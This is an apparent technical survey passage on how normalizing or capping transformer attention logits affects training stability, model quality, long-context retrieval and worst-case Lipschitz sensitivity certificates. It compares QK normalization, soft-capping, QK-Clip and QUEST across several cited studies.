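When g = s ln n, the attention-path term in a normalized head's sensitivity constant also grows like ln n. For weight norms of 1, token vectors of length at most 1 and a norm floor of 0.5, the constant rises from 37 at g = 9.1 to 65 at g = 16.0. Reading a million tokens as sharply as 1,000 therefore increases a single head's constant moderately, but it increases the bound over 12 layers with ordinary residual sums by a factor of about 670.

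A better proof cannot remove the growth in g. Suppose half of the keys point in one direction and have value 1, the other half point in the opposite direction and have value −1, and the query is perpendicular to both. All logits are then 0, and so is the output. If the unit query turns by a small angle φ towards the first group, the logits become about gφ and −gφ, and the output becomes about tanh(gφ). The output therefore changes at rate g near φ = 0, regardless of the number of keys.

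The layer can be far less sensitive on typical inputs. In the model of Chen and colleagues, below the critical scale, its root mean square sensitivity over all directions is at most about 2γ ln n / √d for tokens of length 1. With γ = 1, a million tokens and vectors of 4,096 entries, this bound is 0.43. But a certificate has to cover the worst direction, which in the example above has a sensitivity of 13.8 at the same scale.

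Sharp attention reduces sensitivity at a given input, but sensitivity through the attention path can still grow with text length. A key with 90% of the weight has θ = 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. Holding that weight at 90% as the text grows keeps θ constant but raises g, so sensitivity through the attention path still grows like ln n. It stops growing only if the scale rises faster than needed to hold the weight at 90% and the key takes nearly all the weight. With an adaptive temperature, the proof must also bound the effect of small logit changes on the scale, since they change the entropy that sets it.

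### What Lipschitz transformers can approximate

A Lipschitz bound might also rule out functions that the network should learn. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, prove that a transformer can obey such a bound by construction and still approximate every function in a large class. Their attention layer computes

x − η × (attention-weighted average of Ay over the tokens y),

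where x is the query token, the logits are x · Ay, and A is a learned matrix. The layer takes a step downhill on a convex function of x. If no vector Ay is longer than a, the slope of that function changes at a rate of at most a², and a step size η of at most 2/a² can never move two queries further apart. The layer therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the query. The feed-forward layers use the same idea, like the CPL layer described earlier.

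The same limit on η reduces how far a layer with sharp attention can move x. The average of the vectors Ay has length at most a, so one layer moves x by at most 2/a. If all tokens have length at most 1, the logits lie between −a and a. Giving one key among 1,000 a weight of 90% then requires a ≥ 4.6, so the layer can move x by at most 0.44. For a million keys, a must be at least 8.0, and the limit falls to 0.25. A deep network can add up many of these small steps.

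The theorem covers functions on bounded inputs that output a single number and have Lipschitz constant 1 in the query and some finite Lipschitz constant C in the context. Its guarantee does not depend on the number of tokens, but C depends on how changes in the context are measured. Furuya and colleagues treat the context as a probability distribution and measure changes by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that the tokens' probability mass has to travel. Moving one token among n by a distance r counts as a change of only r/n, so the function's value may change by at most C × r/n.

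This condition suits averages but excludes exact lookups in long texts. Raising the largest entry in a list of n numbers by r raises the maximum by r, so the maximum function needs C to be at least n. For any fixed C, the theorem therefore doesn't cover the maximum of a list longer than C. Veličković and colleagues call a function sharp if its value depends on a constant number of inputs, however many there are, and the maximum is their standard example.

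### When softer attention works better

Less sharpness can also be an advantage. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, study models that learn a task from examples in the prompt when those examples differ from the training data. For a simplified softmax on linear regression, they derive the temperature that minimizes error. If a model is trained on inputs of variance 1 and tested on inputs of variance v, the best temperature approaches v as the number of examples grows, because larger inputs produce larger dot products, which make the head too sharp unless the temperature compensates. QK normalization should remove much of this problem, because rescaling all queries and keys leaves the cosines unchanged.

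Noise in the examples also raises the best temperature, although the effect fades as the prompt gets longer. Demir and Doğan found that the best temperature for Llama2-7B on science questions rose with the share of examples in the prompt that had wrong answers. They estimate this temperature from the variance of the logits divided by their mean. A head that concentrates on one example performs badly if that example is wrong. A low cap would limit this damage, but it would equally limit the head's ability to find the one relevant sentence in a long document.

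## What bounded logits did in trained models

Engineers began to bound attention logits because large models failed to train without some such measure. Dehghani and colleagues ran into the problem in 2023 while building ViT-22B, an image transformer with 22 billion parameters. *MERIT* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the finding that in models approaching 8 billion parameters, the logits grew until each query gave nearly all its weight to one token, and that normalizing queries and keys stopped this. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the failure in small models by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In their runs, training failed once the largest attention logit passed about 10,000.

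That number is only a rough guide: logits above 1,000 were enough for Moonshot AI to introduce QK-Clip, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reaches about 4,800.

Rybakov and colleagues trained the same language model twice, changing only the learning rate. The model trained normally at 0.006 and diverged at 0.008. By step 1,000, the output of the layer that produces queries, keys and values had more than twice the norm in the diverging run.

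Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026) point out in *QUEST* that the gradient for a query is a weighted sum of keys, and the gradient for a key is a weighted sum of queries, so long keys can lead to longer queries and vice versa. A token that already gets most of the attention also dominates both sums, so the head learns little from the other tokens.

Training on large batches of text, which usually involves a higher learning rate, causes the same growth in small models. Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of 125, 355 and 770 million parameters this way with AdamW, a standard optimizer, and saw the largest logit rise sharply. Their own optimizer, MERIT, which restrains the largest entries of the weight matrices, lowered validation loss from 3.470 to 3.280 for the small model, from 3.172 to 2.982 for the medium and from 3.039 to 2.897 for the large. MERIT also sets separate step sizes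 for rows and columns and clips large updates, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to the logits.

### Temperature, soft-capping and normalization compared

Rybakov and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the methods. They trained a language model with 830 million parameters on sequences of 4,096 tokens at six learning rates from 0.006 to 0.08, always from the same random starting point. The table shows the highest rate at which each version still trained.

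| Method | Highest learning rate without divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.006 |
| Fixed temperature of 2 | 0.008 |
| σReparam | 0.02 |
| Soft-capping at 50 | 0.04 |
| QK normalization | 0.04 |
| QK normalization and soft-capping at 50 | 0.06 |
| Normalization of queries, keys and values, without pre-normalization | 0.06 |

The fixed temperature barely helped, as expected, since it lets queries and keys keep growing. Soft-capping and QK normalization did equally well, although they act at different points in the calculation. Rybakov and colleagues also tried normalizing the outputs of the attention block and the feed-forward network in addition to queries and keys. This did not raise the limit any further, so they conclude that queries and keys are the main source of divergence.

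The ranking is coarse because Rybakov and colleagues tested no learning rate between 0.04 and 0.06 and ran each combination only once. The rates are also far above normal. Their ordinary training runs used 0.0003, less than a hundredth of the rate that soft-capping could tolerate.

The last row of the table is the most interesting for a certificate. Normalizing the values bounds their length inside the head, which otherwise requires pre-normalization. Without pre-normalization, a query passes through one normalization instead of two on its way from the residual stream, so a proof has to handle only one norm floor.

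### Normalization against clipping

Developers of large models limit attention logits in different ways. ViT-22B normalizes queries and keys. Gemma 2 uses soft-capping and, according to Rybakov and colleagues, has no QK normalization. Kimi K2 uses QK-Clip because its latent attention stores compressed keys instead of full ones.

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *QK-Normed MLA* that normalization can be used with latent attention. A normalized key is the full key times a set of learned gains, divided by the key's root mean square. The gains are the same for every token, so the program can apply them to the query instead. The root mean square differs from token to token but is a single number for each group of heads that share keys. The program calculates it once, when the token arrives, and stores its inverse with the compressed key. In their test, this added 2 MB to the 72 MB stored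 per layer, and generating a token took 1 to 2% longer at context lengths between 4,000 and 256,000 tokens.

A certificate could also use these stored numbers. The largest gives the length of the shortest key in a text, and a proof about small changes to that text can calculate its norm floor from that length.

Han and colleagues trained two 400-million-parameter models with latent attention on up to 100 billion tokens, one using QK normalization and the other QK-Clip with a threshold of 100. The normalized model had lower training loss throughout and scored higher on seven of eight standard tests, averaging 46.3% against 44.8%. When Han and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold as a stress test, the QK-Clip model broke down at step 884, while the normalized model kept learning.

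This may understate how well clipping can work. In the clipped model, the largest logit stayed near the threshold of 100, so the rule apparently kept rescaling the weights during training, whereas in Kimi K2 it had no effect after the first 70,000 steps. Han and colleagues tried only one threshold, and they note that models with 400 million parameters are too small to predict how the largest models behave.

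Anson and Aitchison tried two QK-Clip thresholds, 30 and 100, on models with about a billion parameters. QK-Clip was unstable at 0.03, the highest of their three learning rates, and worse than the alternatives at 0.003, especially with latent attention. QK normalization gave the best results overall. QuacK, their method of adjusting learning rates, came close to it with ordinary attention and trained about 10% faster because it needs no normalization step. They recommended QuacK for latent attention because they considered normalization impractical there, but the method of Han and colleagues removes that obstacle.

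At the lowest learning rate, 0.0003, Anson and Aitchison found almost no difference between the methods. Their runs lasted 5,000 steps, or about a billion tokens, whereas Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Such short runs can show that a high learning rate breaks a method, but not whether logits would slowly grow over a full training run.

### Effects on quality

In language models, QK normalization with learned gains has slightly improved predictions. The usual measure is perplexity, the number of equally likely next tokens that would be as hard to predict as the real text. Grigorev tested four changes to the architecture of a 70-million-parameter model, and QK normalization on its own lowered the loss the most. Govindarajan and colleagues compared several kinds of normalization on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

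| Experiment | Without QK normalization | With QK normalization | Reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybakov and colleagues, 830 million parameters | Perplexity 11.19 | Perplexity 10.84 | 3.1% |
| Grigorev, 70 million parameters | Loss 3.247 | Loss 3.227 | 2.0% |
| Govindarajan and colleagues, 90 million parameters | Perplexity 28.85 | Perplexity 28.62 | 0.8% |

Rybakov and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.1 for their perplexities, so their improvement is clearly larger than the noise. The other two improvements are small enough that repeated runs might change them noticeably.

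Query-key normalization probably improves predictions for some reason other than bounding the logits. In experiments by Rybakov and colleagues, soft-capping the logits at 50 stabilized training as well as normalization did, but its perplexity of 11.24 was no better than the unmodified model's 11.19. Combining normalization and soft-capping gave 11.00, slightly worse than normalization alone. Normalizing the values as well as the queries and keys gave 10.85, so bounding the values did not measurably worsen perplexity.

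Results on images were less favourable. Govindarajan and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet, with three runs for each version. Ordinary attention classified 72.6% of the validation images correctly. QK normalization with one learned scale per head reached 72.5%, a difference within the variation between runs. Versions with a separate gain for each entry of the query and key vectors reached 71.6 to 71.9%.

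Govindarajan and colleagues attribute this to a loss of flexibility. In ordinary attention, a token can sharpen its own attention by having a long query, or spread it out by having a short one. After QK normalization, all tokens in a head share the same scale. They therefore normalize only the keys, a design they call QUEST. It reached 73.4% on ImageNet and a perplexity of 28.48 on WikiText-103, better than both alternatives.

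An artificial task supports the same point. The model has to find one unusual vector in a sequence and read an answer from it. In about half of the training examples, an easier clue gives away the answer, and a model that learns only this clue fails on the rest. Across many learning rates and random starts, the model learned the real rule in 58% of all runs with QUEST and in almost none with QK normalization. Govindarajan and colleagues suggest that the unusual vector is recognizable partly by its length, which normalization discards. Because they designed the task themselves and the model has only one layer and one head, the result shows that the information in vector lengths can matter but not how often it does.

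With a standard training recipe, training crashed for two larger vision transformers that used ordinary attention. The first reached 79.0% with QK normalization and 79.7% with QUEST, and the second reached 72.5% and 74.9%. But with a newer recipe that had stronger data augmentation and other safeguards, ordinary attention also trained stably at these sizes and reached 82.7% and 83.9%, only 0.5 and 0.2 points behind QUEST.

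QUEST also makes models somewhat more robust to adversarial attacks. The small vision transformer's accuracy rose from 26.6% to 27.3% under AutoAttack and from 54.2% to 56.9% under a weaker, single-step attack. Neither result is a robustness certificate, because a stronger attack could lower the accuracy further.

In *FLARE++*, Puri, Bandreddi and colleagues (2026) normalize the vectors that enter every attention score because their physics simulation model was unstable early in training. Here too, normalization helped the model train without improving its predictions. The new model's error was 25% lower on average than its predecessor's, but adding the normalization alone to the predecessor did not improve its accuracy.

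### Long texts

A limit on the logits restricts attention sharpness more as the text gets longer, so QK normalization might harm retrieval from long documents. None of these language-model experiments tests that. Rybakov and colleagues trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, Anson and Aitchison on 2,048, and Grigorev on at most 1,152. Han and colleagues measured the speed of their method at 256,000 tokens, but their reported accuracy tests use short questions with three worked examples.

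Learned gains can probably avoid most of the problem. A logit cap of 16 lets a head put 90% of its attention weight on one key among a million. A 64-dimensional head starts with a cap of 8, which reaches 16 if training raises the query and key gains by a factor of about 1.4 each.

Gains don't overcome the objection that bounding logits makes attention less flexible, because every query in a head shares them. A scale high enough to let one token attend to a single sentence among a million also applies to tokens that need to average over many words. Finding out whether this matters in practice would require a retrieval test on models that differ only in normalization.

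The closest evidence comes from models that read tables instead of text. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik et al., 2026) describes a family of transformers that predict missing entries in a table from its labelled rows, so a long table is comparable to a long text. The models normalize queries and keys and multiply the logits by a scale that increases with the number of rows. They were trained in three stages, on tables of 1,024 rows, then up to 10,240 and finally up to 60,000. On a benchmark with tables of up to a million rows, the largest model from the first stage matched the final model up to about 1,000 rows, and the largest from the second stage matched it up to about 10,000.

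A scale that grows with length did not by itself preserve the models' accuracy beyond the lengths they had trained on. The largest model ranked first on that benchmark overall but ninth on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Qu and colleagues give the training limit of 60,000 rows as a possible reason. They did not test the same model without normalization, so the result does not show whether normalization contributed to the lower ranking.

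### How far the learned scale moves

Normalization removes the lengths of queries and keys from the logits, but the learned gains can still grow. Han and colleagues plot the largest logit in their normalized model over the 100 billion tokens of training. It rises at first, then levels off below the values of around 100 that they saw with QK-Clip. They attribute the rise to the gains, which is plausible because little else can raise a normalized logit, but the plot doesn't show the gains. The logits could also rise with constant gains if queries and keys became better aligned in training, and the gains could rise without affecting the largest logit in the data.

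The cap for such a model has to be calculated from its gains and its code. The head has 128 entries for content and 64 for position. Han and colleagues normalize the two blocks separately and add their dot products, so with gains of 1 the sum can reach 192. Their formula for ordinary attention divides by the square root of the head size, which would lower this to 13.9, but their formula for the normalized head omits the divisor. Because the gains can be above 1, a largest observed logit below 100 would fit either version.

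In early versions of Qu and colleagues' model, which had no QK normalization, the query and key matrices grew, and then the loss suddenly jumped. After they added normalization with learned gains and another learned scale for each entry of the query, the loss stayed nearly flat, but the gains and the scale kept growing in the first layer that compares rows with each other. The gradients grew only later. Because the gains multiply each other and the scale, their growth compounds.

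Qu and colleagues suspect a feedback loop. When a head spreads its attention widely, the values it averages partly cancel and the output vector is short. Sharper attention makes the output longer, and the residual connection adds it without normalizing it first. If the larger contribution lowers the loss, training favours a higher scale, which makes attention sharper still. They did not test this explanation separately, but normalizing the output before the residual addition stabilized their development runs.

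The final model omits that step because it reduced accuracy in short tests. The step would have been useful for a certificate, because growth in the size of the token vectors is the main reason bounds on whole networks are enormous.

The model released by Qu and colleagues has no learned gains. Each head has a single learned coefficient, and weight decay, a training rule that pulls parameters toward zero, limits its growth. They report stable training with this design in two 16-bit number formats, FP16 and BF16. A run of 100,000 steps took 5.08 hours, down from 6.95 with an earlier design that needed slower 32-bit arithmetic.

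Even this restrained coefficient can change a lot. In the first training stage of the models that predict numbers, switching from FP16 to BF16 raised the average coefficient in one layer about 30-fold and made predictions worse, so Qu and colleagues trained that stage in FP16. BF16 covers a wider range of numbers with less precision, so models trained with otherwise identical recipes can end up with very different logit caps.

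For the example head with weight norms of 1, a norm floor of 0.5 and g = 8, multiplying the gain by 30 would raise the sensitivity constant from 33 to 961. Anyone planning to certify a model therefore has to monitor the gains during training, because the loss may not show that they have grown.

### What a stable run says about a certificate

Stable training requires only that logits stay moderate on the training data, and several models trained stably without any cap. Anson and Aitchison stabilized a model at a learning rate of 0.03 by lowering the rate for its query and key matrices. The newer vision recipe tested by Govindarajan and colleagues also used unmodified attention. In both cases an untested input could still produce a very large logit. The plots of the largest logit in these studies show only the values reached on the data, whereas a certificate for a normalized head also depends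 on the shortest query and key anywhere in the certified set.

Of the designs that trained well, QUEST has an unusual advantage for a proof. It never divides by the length of a query, so short queries do no harm, and only the keys need a norm floor. If a query moves by a small distance, the logit moves by at most that distance, since the key has length 1. If a key moves, the logit moves by at most the length of the query times the movement of the normalized key. The steps that led to the constant for a head with QK normalization then give

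L ≤ ‖W_V‖ × (1 + G (1 + κ_k)), with G = ‖W_Q‖ R.

G is the logit cap that follows from the query matrix and the longest token vector, and κ_k is the ratio for keys defined earlier. With full QK normalization, the corresponding term is g (κ_q + κ_k). If both caps and both ratios were 8, the bound would be 73‖W_V‖ for QUEST and 129‖W_V‖ for QK normalization. QUEST's drawback is that G depends on a trained matrix, and nothing in the design limits it. In the runs by Govindarajan and colleagues, the queries behind the largest logits stayed steady in length without such a limit, but a worst-case G has to be computed from the trained weights.

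Soft-capping after normalization tolerated one of the highest learning rates, but it does not limit the sensitivity constant, because the soft-cap barely reduces how fast logits change near 0. The constant can be known before training only if the gains are fixed or have a hard upper limit.

Nobody in these studies measured how much such a restriction hurts performance. The 0.8 to 3.1% improvements in perplexity come from models with gains that were free to grow or, in Grigorev's case, a free scale in place of the gains. A fixed soft-cap of 50 caused no measurable loss in performance, but it hardly restricts attention at any realistic sequence length. Rybakov and colleagues fixed the temperature at 2, but only to see when training diverged. The released Kumo models have no gains, yet each head still learns its own coefficient. Newhouse and colleagues lowered the scale in their Lipschitz-bounded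 transformers, but they restricted every weight matrix at the same time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the loss of accuracy.

A direct test would train normalized models with the scale fixed at 8, 16 and 32, train another with trainable gains on the same text, and compare their perplexities at several context lengths. With the norm floor and weight norms of the example head, these scales correspond to sensitivity constants of 33, 65 and 129. If the model with a scale of 16 matched the one with trainable gains up to 100,000 tokens, a designer could fix the scale in advance with almost no increase in perplexity. If its perplexity were higher even at 4,096 tokens, where a scale of 16 is enough to single out one matching key, the likely cause would be the lack of flexibility that Govindarajan and colleagues describe, which a higher fixed scale would not fix.
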